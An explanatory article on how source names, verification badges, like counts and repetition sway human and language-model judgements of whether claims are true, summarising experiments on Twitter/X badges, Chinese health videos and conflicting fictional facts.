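# How source labels, verification marks and popularity figures affect AI judgements of truth

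## Source and popularity cues, and how they sway people

On social media, a claim usually appears with information about who posted it and how other people received it, such as an account name, a badge or a count of likes. These are cues, meaning information that accompanies a claim but is not part of its content or the evidence for it. Psychologists and communication researchers have long studied how cues influence people. More recently, researchers have begun running similar experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because people now ask chatbots whether something they saw online is true.

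A user might give a chatbot the claim that a city's tap water is unsafe to drink today. The claim is the same whether it appears on its own, in a post from the city's water agency with a mark verifying that the account belongs to a government body, or in a post from an unknown account with a million likes.

The model receives the claim and the cues around it in one input. When a user pastes text, the software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), so the agency's name, the word "verified" and the number of likes are in the same sequence as the claim. In a screenshot, the badge is a small patch of coloured pixels. Chat software labels which messages come from the user, but nothing inside a message marks which parts are evidence and which are decoration. The weight the model gives a badge therefore depends on what it learned in training and on any instructions it has.

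Source and popularity cues may deserve some weight. A water agency's name is a good reason to believe its warning about the water, because the agency tests it. A million likes is a much weaker reason, since hardly any of the people who liked the warning can have tested the water. A cue becomes a distractor when it shifts a judgement more than its value as evidence warrants. Authority bias means giving a source's standing more weight than it deserves when judging a claim. The bandwagon effect, which some papers call the herd effect, means moving towards a view because many others appear to hold it.

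To measure a cue's influence, experimenters keep the claim fixed and change only the cue. The version with no source information is called the blind condition. Suppose a model gives the water warning a 60% chance of being true in the blind condition and 90% under the agency's name. The name has raised its estimate by 30 percentage points. Experiments on people often need separate, randomly assigned groups, because someone who has already seen a post can't judge it afresh. A model can judge each version in a separate conversation with no memory of the other, so researchers can compare its answers item by item. The 30-point gap is not necessarily an error, because the right size depends on how much more likely the agency is to issue such a warning when it is true than when it is false.

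### What a verification mark certifies

Twitter introduced verification marks in 2009, after finding that removing impostors' accounts was not enough to deal with them. Other large platforms followed, mostly with a similar tick. Under the old criteria, preserved in X's *Legacy Verification policy*, an account had to be authentic, notable and active, and its owner had to confirm their identity through an official website, an official email address or a government document. The mark confirmed that the account belonged to the person or body it named, but not that its posts were accurate. A confirmed identity still has some value as evidence, because it lets readers apply what they know about that person's record.

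On 9 November 2022, Twitter began selling its blue verification mark to any user for $8 a month, without checking identity. Impostors soon appeared, including one who posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Xiao, Wang and colleagues report in *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) that Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account, by which time Eli Lilly's market value had fallen by billions of dollars, though they caution that the link between the post and the fall is hard to establish.

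Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I'm John Travolta…but I'm not John Travolta*, tracked the verification policies of eight platforms. Twitter paused paid verification after two days and brought it back on 12 December, this time requiring a working phone number. Accounts verified under the old rules kept their marks, which looked identical to the paid ones in the feed. Readers had to open the profile page to tell them apart. Twitter began winding down the old scheme on 1 April 2023.

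X (formerly Twitter) states that its blue mark means the account has a paid subscription and meets some eligibility requirements, including a confirmed phone number, recent activity and no signs of deception. X also says the mark "does not mean that the account has been ID verified", though subscribers can opt for a separate identity check. X gives a gold mark to official organisation accounts on its business plan and a grey one to governments, multilateral organisations and their officials. According to X's *About grey checkmark*, applicants for the grey mark must upload identity documents or link a government email address. A grey mark beside the water agency's name is therefore decent evidence that the warning comes from the agency, while a blue mark is much weaker evidence.

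*Renting credibility* (Samyn and Rossetti, 2026), written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, attributes users' confusion to X changing what the badge meant without changing how it looked. The European Commission took a similar view in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), the paid badge was one of three breaches because it deceives users and exposes them to scams. X now calls accounts with the blue badge "Premium" instead of "verified" in the European Economic Area. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches, according to *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (The Star, 2026), while X's appeal against the fine continued.

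Xiao and colleagues measured the confusion in a January 2023 survey of 299 US adults. Asked what Twitter currently required for a blue mark, 52% wrongly included confirmation of identity, while 57% knew that the mark now required payment. Some respondents evidently believed that Twitter required both. Most did not recognise the newer colours, with 80% saying they did not know what gold meant and 87% saying the same of grey. Yet when asked in an open question what a verified badge meant, only 7% mentioned credibility or factual reliability, while 61% said that the account holder was who they claimed to be. The typical mistake therefore concerned what Twitter had checked about the account, and few people thought that it had checked the posts.

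Understanding may have improved since. In the later survey by Powers and colleagues, which finished in August 2023, 25% of the participants who described Twitter's policy in their own words said it confirmed identity, down from 52% in the earlier survey. The fall is partly due to the method, because people mention fewer things when they answer an open question than when they tick boxes on a list.

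Xiao and colleagues compared the status of 2.85 million accounts before and after the new rules and found that accounts promoting cryptocurrencies, posting conservative political content or praising Musk were disproportionately likely to gain the badge. A language model's training text may well contain both the old and new meanings of "verified", and the word alone does not show which one applies in a given post. Other platforms add further meanings. Douyin, the Chinese video platform, for example, has its own account categories.

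### Badges and belief

Several experiments suggest that a verification badge does not make people believe a post, which would make sense if they read the badge as a statement about identity. Neely and Witkowski tested this in August 2023 on 534 social media users in Florida (*Social Media Authentication and Users' Assessments of Health Information*). They used two real posts by doctors, one on the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines and one on a study that found no link between measles vaccines and autism. Half of the participants saw each post with its blue mark, and the other half saw it with the mark edited out.

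For the COVID-19 post, 58.3% of those who saw the verification mark were very or somewhat confident that the information was accurate, compared with 55.2% of those who did not. For the measles post, the figures were 59.9% and 54.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the mark did not make people more likely to follow the doctor. Participants' existing trust in public health officials mattered far more. Those who trusted officials a lot had about 14 times the odds of judging the COVID-19 post accurate, compared with those who had no trust in them.

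The result rules out a large effect of the badge on these posts, but not a small one. With roughly 267 people in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a true difference of five points, and both observed differences were toward greater belief. Some participants probably never noticed the badge, since only a little over half of users did in an earlier experiment. Neely and Witkowski chose not to draw attention to it because they wanted to measure its effect in ordinary use.

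By August 2023 people could buy a blue mark on Twitter, so it was quite reasonable for readers to be indifferent to it. But Vaidya and colleagues had also found in 2019, when Twitter still checked identities, that the mark did not make posts more credible. A separate experiment by Edgerly and Vraga reached the same conclusion.

The effect of a verification mark changes when two posts contradict each other. Powers and colleagues showed 1,600 US participants a pair of invented posts from similar accounts, only one of which carried a verification mark. In one pair, two accounts claiming to be the same police department disagreed about a bomb threat. In the other, two doctors disagreed about whether coffee raises the risk of a made-up disease. The researchers randomised which account had the mark and kept the pictures, like counts and posting times constant. When asked which post was more likely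 to be correct, 43.9% of participants favoured the verified account, 24.1% favoured the unverified one and 32.1% said it could be either.

The two accounts would have drawn about equal support if the mark had no effect, so it evidently served as a tie-breaker for people with little other information. Yet 52% of participants reported that the mark had no effect on their choice. Choices did not differ between Facebook and Twitter, although Facebook still required a government document at the time and Twitter did not. The terms of verification did matter once participants had read an explicit, hypothetical policy. When the policy required government identification, 78% thought the verified account's post more credible, compared with 72% when a phone number or email address was enough. Whether the account holder had paid made no significant difference.

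Powers and colleagues point out that people scrolling through a feed rarely see two contradictory posts side by side, and that their participants may have studied the posts with unusual care. This matters for test design because a cue that seems to have no effect when people judge one post can seem influential when they must choose between two.

### Likes, shares and what other people think

Engagement figures count the views, likes, shares and comments on a post. They appeal to what communication researchers call the endorsement heuristic, the tendency to find information credible because other people seem to. The best-known experiment on this heuristic with engagement figures is *Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020), which analysed 19 months of play in Fakey, a game that imitates a social media feed. Each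 round offered ten current news articles, five from mainstream outlets and five from sources that fact-checkers and news organisations had flagged as unreliable. Players could share, like, fact-check or skip each article, and they earned points for sharing or liking the mainstream ones and for fact-checking the others.

The game displayed a combined number of likes and shares beside each article. It drew the number at random, up to a million, so low-credibility articles were as likely to look popular as mainstream ones. About 8,600 players saw some 120,000 articles. The higher the number beside a low-credibility article, the more often players liked or shared it (rank correlation 0.97) and the less often they fact-checked it (−0.97). The pattern was weaker for mainstream articles (0.66 and −0.62).

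To get those near-perfect correlations, Avram and colleagues sorted the articles into bins by the size of the displayed figure and correlated the bins with the average rates in each. A rank correlation of 0.97 means that sharing rose almost without exception from one bin to the next, but it doesn't measure how steeply. A player-by-player analysis confirmed that the rates differed between low, medium and high figures, though overall players still fact-checked unreliable articles more often than they liked or shared them.

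Avram and colleagues suggest that a high figure works like repeated exposure. If so, it would resemble the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer because they have seen it before. A reader may also take a thousand shares for a thousand independent endorsements, when many may come from fake accounts or from people influenced by the count. The game's results cannot show which explanation is right. The game also recorded what players did with an article, not whether they believed it, and it had no blind condition because every article carried a number.

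A series of five experiments from 2024, with 20,477 participants, included that missing comparison. In the largest test of likes, 7,788 people rated the reliability of misleading headlines shown with high, low or no counts of likes, retweets and comments. The average rating was 3.07 without counts, 2.76 with low counts and 2.68 with high counts. Unexpectedly, seeing counts made people slightly more sceptical, and high counts did not make headlines seem more reliable than low ones did. A follow-up with 628 people found a similar but statistically insignificant pattern, and no sign that the counts changed people's estimates of how many others believed the headline.

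That last result may explain the others. A like can express amusement or outrage as well as agreement, and platforms usually don't show a count of dislikes for comparison. Participants did respond when the researchers instead told them what percentage of earlier participants had judged a headline reliable. Their estimates of how widely others believed the headlines averaged 61 when a majority had endorsed them, 32 when a majority had been sceptical, and 49 with no cue. An endorsing majority also raised the headlines' reliability rating from 2.34 to 2.83, but a sceptical majority did not significantly lower it. In the statistical analysis, people's estimates of what others believed fully accounted for the effect of the percentages.

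Fakey and the 2024 experiments conflict less than they seem to. Fakey players chose what to share, while participants in the 2024 experiments rated reliability, and a high count may well affect sharing more than belief. Studies of people support a bandwagon effect on belief when participants learn what others think, but offer little support for one from like counts alone.

Tang and Millet (2026), in *Examining the influence of social media cues and platform perceptions*, tested source and popularity cues in one experiment. Their 271 participants judged whether posts were real or fake news, and the posts varied in the credibility of the source and in the amount of endorsement from other users. High endorsement had no significant effect, though a sample of that size could miss a modest one. A credible source made participants more accurate on real news but less accurate on fake news.

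We would expect this pattern if a trusted name makes people more willing to believe the post below it. These participants already tended to accept posts as real. They called 60% of all posts real, and correctly classified 77% of the real news but only 57% of the fake. The source cue would have appeared to improve judgement in an experiment that used only real posts, and to worsen it in one that used only fake posts.

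## Chinese health videos shown with and without the channel's name

In *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models on Cognitive Biases in Chinese Short-Video Misinformation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to judge health claims from short videos, with and without the name of the account that had posted the video. The name made the models more inclined to accept a claim, whether it was true or false, when the account belonged to a government body, a state-affiliated news outlet or a non-profit organisation. Tang and Millet's participants responded to credible sources in much the same way.

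The videos came from Douyin and Kuaishou, two of China's most popular video apps. China had about 1.05 billion users of short-video platforms by June 2024, according to RSIS's *Battling Falsehoods on China's Short Video Platforms* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. The average user spent 151 minutes a day on them in 2023. The median video in the experiment had 9,100 likes and 3,800 shares, and the most popular had 1.4 million likes.

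### Choosing and labelling the videos

The dataset contains 100 false videos and 100 true ones. To find the false ones, Huang and colleagues started with 100 debunkings by professional fact-checking channels on Douyin and on Bilibili, another Chinese video site. They searched Douyin and Kuaishou for the original videos. For each video, they wrote out the argument, noted where it failed and collected the fact-checkers' evidence, which could be an academic paper, a national standard, a legal document or common knowledge.

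They sorted the failures into three types. Some videos contain an experimental error, such as a kitchen demonstration that is badly designed or has nothing to do with the claim. Others contain a logical fallacy, so the conclusion does not follow from what the speaker says. The rest contain a fabricated claim, for which the speaker has no basis. Logical fallacies were the hardest for the models to detect.

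For the true half, Huang and colleagues took verified claims from Piyao, a central Chinese website for refuting rumours, and looked for 100 promotional or educational videos that made the same claims. They wanted the true videos to resemble the false ones in topic and style. The two halves together cover health in a broad sense: 78 videos are about medicine and lifestyle, 44 about processed food and additives, 41 about fresh produce and livestock, and 37 about household chemicals, appliances and materials.

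Some of the true-or-false labels depend on when someone makes the claim. One video labelled false warns that nonstick pan coatings contain toxic substances that build up in the body. Huang and colleagues say that this used to be true but that modern materials have solved the problem. Another video wrongly warns against reusing a common type of plastic bottle, saying that it releases harmful chemicals when heated. A model that relies on older information may get such claims wrong, and people could dispute these labels more easily than the label on an invented claim. A disputed label matters less for measuring the effect of the channel's name than for a model's overall score, because the label is the same with and without the name.

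The dataset's false videos were chosen because a fact-checker had debunked them, and its true videos because they matched a claim on an official website. As a result, the accounts behind the true videos may look more official than those behind the false ones, and this gap may be larger than in an ordinary feed.

### Ratings and the belief score

The eight models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Seed-1.6-Thinking from ByteDance, which owns Douyin. All accept images as well as text. The versions date from November 2024 to July 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

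The instructions told the model to act as an expert fact-checker looking for online misinformation. The model had to break the claim into its main assertions, check each against its own knowledge, explain its reasoning and give a rating. The scale ran from 1 (very confident that the content has no misinformation) to 7 (very confident that it does), with 4 as neutral.

Huang and colleagues convert each rating into a belief score, which measures how firmly a model rates false content false, or true content true. If *r* is the rating, then:

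- for a false video, the belief score is 100 × (*r* − 4) / 3, or 0 if that is negative;
- for a true video, the belief score is 100 × (4 − *r*) / 3, or 0 if that is negative.

Suppose a model rates the false claim about plastic bottles 6. Its score is 100 × (6 − 4) / 3, or about 67. If it lowers its rating to 5 when shown the channel's name, its score falls to 33. If the claim were true, a rating of 6 would score 0. A model's overall score is its average across the videos.

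The belief score treats every wrong answer alike, so a model scores 0 whether it rates a false video 4 or 1. If an impressive name moves a model from neutral about a false claim to completely convinced of it, the score does not change. The score can therefore understate a name's effect on claims the model already tended to believe.

The overall scores also need careful reading because they average results on true and false videos. A model that called every video true with full confidence would score 100 on the true half and 0 on the false half, for an average of 50. Random ratings would average about 29, and always answering 4 would score 0. When the models received video frames and a transcript, o3 averaged 35.2, which is below the score for calling everything true. This was because it rarely rated videos as accurate, and so scored only 16.3 on the true half, not because it was especially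 gullible. Qwen-VL-Max was more inclined to rate videos as accurate, scoring 80.0 on true videos and 21.7 on false ones.

Huang and colleagues tested several kinds of input, including on-screen text, transcripts and video frames. The models did best, with an average score of 65.3, when they read only the video's main claim, which the researchers had written out by hand. With the frames and transcript, the average was 55.8. But the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the models' explanations of what was wrong in the false videos, and these were more accurate when the models had the frames and transcript. This makes sense, since a model can recognise a familiar rumour from one line of text but can't describe a faulty demonstration it hasn't seen.

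The main comparison with and without names uses the written claim alone, so it tests how a name changes a model's view of the claim without any influence from the video. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the debunkings may have been in the models' training text, so some of the claims were probably already familiar. When a model firmly recognises a rumour, a name can do little to change its judgement. On false videos from unverified accounts, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.3 both with and without the name.

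### Douyin's account categories

Huang and colleagues sorted the accounts into four categories, following Douyin's verification system:

- **Unverified** accounts have no official verification.
- **Individual** accounts have a yellow mark and belong to public figures, experts in a field or influential creators.
- **Enterprise** accounts have a blue mark and belong to companies or brands.
- **Organisation** accounts have a red mark and belong to government agencies, state-affiliated media or non-profit organisations.

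Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw the boundaries differently in *Quality, reliability, and engagement of COPD-related videos on Chinese short-form video platforms*, which examines videos about chronic lung disease on Douyin, Kuaishou and Bilibili. They describe the yellow mark in much the same way, but say that the blue mark generally covers institutions of all kinds, including hospitals, media organisations and government agencies. Under that description, many of the accounts that Huang and colleagues call organisations would have the same colour mark as companies. The line between enterprise and organisation accounts may therefore be less firm than the four categories suggest.

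The models never saw these four categories, which Huang and colleagues used afterwards to sort the results. To reveal the source, they added one sentence after the claim: "This short video was uploaded by", followed by the channel name (the name of the account that posted the video, which they call the channel ID). The sentence did not mention a verification mark or its colour, and the instructions did not cover what to do with the name. A model could work out that an account was official only if the name showed it, as the name of a city health commission would, or if it had learned about the account in training.

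### What changed when the models saw the name

The scores below, which come from two tables in the paper by Huang and colleagues, are averages over the eight models.

| Account category | False videos, no name | False videos, with name | True videos, no name | True videos, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 72.0 | 73.0 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Individual | 53.0 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 57.2 |
| Enterprise | 61.5 | 61.8 | 76.3 | 81.7 |
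| Organisation | 47.1 | 36.8 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
| All videos | 66.2 | 66.1 | 64.5 | 70.0 |

Showing organisation names lowered the score on false videos by 10.3 points and raised it on true ones by 10.1. Both changes are consistent with more trust in the account. On false videos, the scores for the other three categories changed by a point or less.

Huang and colleagues base their case for authority bias on the gap between categories. With names, the models scored 73.0 on false videos from unverified accounts and 36.8 on false videos from organisations, a gap of 36 points. Without names, the scores were 72.0 and 47.1, so 25 points of the gap have nothing to do with the names, which account for the other 11. Slick production can't explain the 25 points, because the models were reading written claims. The false claims from organisations were harder to recognise as false.

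Huang and colleagues notice that the gap exists even when the channels' names are not shown, and suggest that verified accounts produce more deceptive content. False videos from individual and enterprise accounts were harder for the models than those from unverified accounts. When government agencies or news outlets get something wrong, they may also tend to make plausible mistakes rather than spread outlandish rumours. However, the dataset has very few false videos from organisations on which to base such a conclusion.

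Uncertainty alone does not explain the 10-point drop when organisation names were added, even though uncertain judgements are easier to change. The false videos from individual accounts were also hard for the models to judge, with a score of 53.0 without names, yet adding the names lowered that score by less than a point. The two groups of claims may differ in other ways, however.

Showing the channel's name raised the average score across all the videos from 65.3 to 68.1. All eight models improved, by between 0.6 points (o3) and 6.5 points (Seed). Nearly all of the gain came from true videos, where the average rose by 5.5 points. The average on false videos hardly changed, because organisations posted so few of them. The name did harm on one group of false videos, which would be missed by anyone who looked only at overall accuracy and concluded that models should see the name.

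### How many false videos came from organisations

The published scores imply that there were six false organisation videos. A model can score only 0, 33.3, 66.7 or 100 on a single video, so its average over six videos must be a multiple of 100/18, or about 5.6. All 16 scores for the false organisation videos (eight models, each with and without names) are such multiples, allowing for rounding.

The same reasoning gives 64 false videos from unverified accounts, 14 from individuals and 16 from enterprises. Of the true videos, 27 came from unverified accounts, 29 from individuals, 26 from enterprises and 18 from organisations. Weighting each category's score by these counts reproduces Huang and colleagues' overall score for each model, which is good evidence that the counts are right. By these counts, six of the 24 organisation videos (25%) were false, compared with 64 of the 91 videos from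 unverified accounts (70%).

With only six videos, small rating changes have a large effect on the score. If a model lowers its rating of one false video from 6 to 5, its score for the category falls by 5.6 points. The drop from 47.1 to 36.8 reflects a net loss of 15 rating points across 48 pairs of ratings from eight models. Seed lost five points, o3 lost four, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lost two each, and the two Gemini models lost one each. The two Qwen models did not change.

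Changes on two of the six videos could have produced these figures. The result shows that channel names can make models more likely to accept a false claim, but 10 points is a poor estimate of the general effect, because a different set of false videos from official accounts might easily have given a drop of 3 points or 20.

The Qwen models' scores on the false videos stayed steady, but the names still affected their judgements. On true videos from organisations, the name raised Qwen-VL-Max's score from 61.0 to 72.3 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 52.0 to 72.3. Both models already scored low on the false videos, at about 28, so they had probably rated several of them neutral or true. The belief score cannot fall below 0, so it could not show any further trust in those videos.

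Huang and colleagues also compared the ratings directly, subtracting each rating without the name from the rating with it. This avoids the problem because a move from 4 to 1 counts in full. With true and false videos combined, the change was least favourable to videos from unverified accounts and most favourable to those from organisations. This comparison supports the view that official names earn extra trust, though most of its organisation videos were true.

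In the scores without names, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have identical figures for organisations: 61.0 on false videos, 59.3 on true ones and 60.2 on average. This is probably a coincidence rather than a copying mistake. Six videos allow only 19 possible scores, and GPT-4o and Seed also scored 61.0 on the false ones. Each Gemini model's figures also add up to its own overall score, which would be unlikely if someone had pasted one model's results into the other's row.

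The combined score for organisations barely changes, from 54.3 without names to 54.2 with them. That score weights the false and true videos equally as groups, although there were three times as many true ones. If each video counts equally, the score rises from 57.8 without names to 62.8 with them. The names therefore improved the models' judgements of organisation videos overall but worsened their judgements of the false ones. These results don't settle whether it is biased or sensible for a model to rely on such names.

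### The effect of having any name at all

Authority can't fully explain the changes in scores on true videos. Adding the names of unverified accounts raised the score on these videos by 5.4 points, as much as adding the names of enterprises did. Seed's score rose from 49.3 to 71.7 on true videos from unverified accounts, slightly more than it rose on those from organisations. The score of o3 rose from 38.3 to 55.7 on true videos from unverified accounts but didn't change on those from organisations.

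There are several possible reasons. The added sentence identifies the claim as coming from a short video, which may change how literally the model reads it. Some unverified accounts may have informative names, such as those that mention a doctor or a speciality. Or a model may treat any named source as slightly better than none. Comparing a name with no name cannot separate these effects from trust in official bodies.

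Seed's results on the false videos look more like authority bias. Its score fell by less than three points when it was given the names of unverified accounts, but from 61.0 to 33.3 when it was given the names of organisations. However, this evidence comes from only one model and six videos. A better test of whether the source's identity matters would attach a source name to every claim and vary only the name.

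### Swapping the names between videos

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL by randomly reassigning the channel names on the videos. They paired each video with five names from accounts that had posted false videos and five from accounts that had posted true ones. A false claim about food additives, for instance, could appear under the name of an account that had posted an accurate video about sleep. They ran the test with the claim alone and again with the video's frames and transcript.

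Both models were more likely to accept a video's content, giving it a lower misinformation rating, when the name came from the true videos' accounts. This held for true and false videos and for both kinds of input. A name from a trustworthy-looking account therefore made the models' ratings more accurate for true videos and less accurate for false ones.

The test with shuffled names is stronger evidence than the comparison with and without names. The claim and the sentence introducing the name stay the same when the name changes, so neither can produce the difference. The random pairing also breaks the link between an account and the kind of claims it posts. In the original pairings, a model might have recognised that a particular channel had made a particular claim, or used the name to work out what an ambiguous claim meant. After shuffling, neither would consistently favour one group of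 names. The test also uses all 200 videos, so it does not depend on six false ones from organisations.

The average effect was modest. In the charts by Huang and colleagues, which appear to use a 100-point scale, all the average shifts are in single digits. But a few names could have had a large effect that doesn't show in an average over many, and most of the names may have carried little information for the models.

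Huang and colleagues investigated this by asking the same two models whether each channel was reliable, with a yes-or-no answer. GPT-4o rated 2.25% of the names from false videos reliable, compared with 28.8% of the names from true ones. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 1.12% and 19.2%. The percentages for the false videos correspond to two names and one name out of 89. (There are fewer names than videos because some accounts posted more than one.)

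The models could therefore tell the two groups of accounts apart to some extent without seeing any of their videos. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model's assessment of the channel influences its verdict on the claim. This is plausible, because names the models rated reliable were far more common in the group that earned more trust. A more direct test would compare individual names to see whether those a model rates reliable also change its ratings most. If most of the shift came from names the models rated unreliable, the explanation would be wrong.

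The shuffled test also provides less evidence about official accounts than the comparison by category does, because it groups names by whether the account had posted a true or a false video, and each group mixes companies, individuals and public bodies. By the counts above, 73 of the 100 true videos came from verified accounts of some kind, compared with 36 of the false ones. Official-sounding names were therefore more common in the group that the models trusted, but so were the names of companies and verified individuals. The test also covers only two of the eight models and excludes Seed, whose score changed most when names appeared.

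Pairing channel names with videos at random may also have weakened the effect. Some combinations must have been odd, such as a cookware brand offering medical advice, and a model may discount a source that seems out of place. In the version with video frames, some frames may still have shown the real channel's logo or presenter, which would conflict with the substituted name. An official name could have more influence when it fits the subject and nothing in the video contradicts it.

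### The missing badge

Huang and colleagues attribute the authority bias they found to the accounts' verification status. However, the models were given the accounts' names but not their verification marks, so the experiment can't show that models respond to the marks. The experiments on people by Neely and Witkowski and by Powers and colleagues did vary the mark.

A channel's name and its verification mark can reinforce each other. Anyone can choose an official-sounding name, but a red mark would show that Douyin had checked the account. The mark might add nothing to a name the model already treats as reliable, or it might make a large difference to an unfamiliar one. A screenshot from the app could include both, along with the view and like counts that Huang and colleagues tested separately. To measure the effect of the mark, researchers would have to keep the claim and the channel name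 fixed and vary only whether the model is told that the account is verified and in which category.

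## Conflicting facts from governments, newspapers and anonymous accounts

The claims and channels in the experiment with Chinese videos were real, so the models may have known them from training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by inventing the facts and the sources. They gave 13 language models two conflicting versions of a fact, each attributed to a different source, and measured which version the models favoured. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. But showing an anonymous account's version twice was usually enough to reverse this preference.

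Chatbots face this kind of conflict when they search for documents and answer from what they find. Two pages may give different dates for the same event, and the model has to pick one or report the disagreement.

### Building the conflicts

Schuster and colleagues took 373 entries from NeoQA, an existing collection of fictional people, places, organisations, products and events. Each entry lists details such as a person's profession or a company's headquarters. For each detail, they created four plausible alternatives. They changed numbers by up to 20% and exact dates by up to a year, and drew values such as eye colour from a list. For details that depend on the rest of the entry, such as a profession, they had a language model suggest alternatives. One of the researchers checked every alternative by hand and removed implausible values and any proper names that have a Wikipedia article. This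 left 7,440 conflicting pairs.

One pair of tables describes Sarah Kim, a fictional small business owner of "Evendese" nationality. The tables differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The model has to choose between the dates by answering A or B, though neither is more plausible. When the tables had no sources, the models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so the altered values were about as believable as the originals.

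There were four types of invented source:

- **Government agencies**, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights.
- **Newspapers**, whose names combined a common American pattern ("The … Herald") with a fictional place.
- **People**, with common American first names and surnames.
- **Social media accounts**, with random usernames such as @GrantedMortal7505.

If the newspapers had been real, a preference for one might have reflected its own reputation rather than a general trust in newspapers. (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, a study of twelve models, examines preferences for particular publishers, journals and platforms.) But the invented names don't completely isolate the effect of government status. Schuster and colleagues created agencies to suit each type of entry, so a civil registry vouched for a person's date of birth. A registry is an obvious authority on birth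 dates, unlike a newspaper or a stranger. Some of the preference for government may therefore be a preference for the body responsible for the record.

### Calculating a source preference

Schuster and colleagues did not count the models' written answers. They looked at the probabilities a model gave to the letters A and B as its next token, and rescaled them to add up to 100%. The source preference is the change in the probability of an answer once the competing answers have sources:

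source preference = P(answer, with sources) − P(answer, without sources)

Suppose that without sources a model gives the first table's date a 40% chance and the second table's 60%, because it tends to pick whatever comes second. Attributing the first table to the registry and the second to an anonymous account raises the probability of the first table's date to 70%. The source preference is 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points in favour of the registry.

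Many of the models had a strong tendency to pick the first or second table, so Schuster and colleagues tested every pair in both orders. For example, when the registry's table comes second, a model might pick it 60% of the time without sources and 80% with them, a preference of 20 points. If the preference were 30 points in the other order, the average would be 25. Models that chose more by position tended to show weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), which suggests that the measured preferences are, if anything, too small.

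### The ranking of sources

The 13 models came from four families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. The models have public weights and range from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. All 13 favoured a version with any of the four types of source over one marked "No source available". For Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest, the name of a government agency added about 30 points compared with no source.

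When both versions had sources, the models overall ranked government first, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Each model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that favoured government over newspapers and newspapers over individuals also favoured government over individuals. The overall ranking stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues changed the answer letters to numbers, reworded the instruction or made the sources less prominent.

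Differences between sources of the same type usually mattered less. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but personal characteristics had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles. They also slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject of the question. Usernames that looked like real names had no consistent advantage over random ones.

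Schuster and colleagues describe the ranking without recommending it. They point out that special interests can capture institutions, and that institutions can drown out people who know better.

### What models say about sources and what they do

Schuster and colleagues also asked the 13 models directly, with questions such as which of two sources is more reliable, without showing any conflicting facts. They compared the answers with the choices each model made when facts did conflict. This covered 15 contrasts between sources, such as government against newspapers or old against young, for a total of 195 comparisons.

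In 139 of them, the model's stated preference was for the same source as its actual one, and was significantly stronger. This is unsurprising, because a direct question gives the model no information except the sources. But in 38 cases, about one in five, the model significantly favoured one source when asked directly and the other when choosing between facts. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured young people's versions of facts over old people's, but favoured old people when asked directly. Most reversals made an unusual model's preference match that of the other models, and agreement between the models rose from 0.59 to 0.77.

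A model's assessment of a source therefore doesn't reliably predict how the model will use it. This weakens Huang and colleagues' explanation for the effect of channel names, which relied on prompting models to assess whether the channels were reliable.

Newer models can also recognise a better source without relying on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models conflicting reports from two observers. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records had no effect on which report it chose. GPT-6 Sol identified the better record every time and always chose the report from the observer who had it.

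### Two accounts, or one account twice

Earlier studies found that models tend to choose the majority answer when documents disagree. But if two out of three documents give the same answer, that answer has more sources and its text also appears twice. Either could affect the model's choice.

To separate them, Schuster and colleagues set a government agency, the most favoured type of source, against social media accounts, the least favoured. The agency's table always appeared once. The conflicting version appeared in one of three ways:

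- **Two accounts, two tables:** the same table appeared twice, each time under a different account.
- **Two accounts, one table:** the table appeared once, with both accounts named in its heading.
- **One account, two tables:** the same table appeared twice under the same account.

They then measured how far each arrangement shifted the source preference compared with showing one account's table once. The table below gives the average shifts across the 13 models, in percentage points, by number of accounts and number of times the text appeared.

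| | Text appears once | Text appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| One account | Starting point | 30.04 |
| Two accounts | 6.17 | 33.90 |

All 13 models kept favouring the government agency over two accounts that shared a table, but favoured the same two accounts when each had its own table. When a single account's table appeared twice, every model except Llama-3.1-70B favoured the account.

Repeating the text produced most of the shift. It added 30 points with one account and about 28 with two, while naming a second account added only 6 points when the text appeared once and about 4 when it appeared twice. These differences are approximate because the published averages ignore the direction of each change. If the models' answers had depended mainly on the number of supporting accounts, two accounts sharing a table should have had much more influence, and repetition by a single account should have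 had none.

The clearest error in the experiment was trusting a table more because it was repeated. The same account giving the same table again adds no evidence, whereas a second account might have checked the date independently, which could justify some extra trust. Most models even favoured a repeated table with no source over a single table that had one. The effect was stronger when neither version had a source, so having a source did partly offset the effect of repetition.

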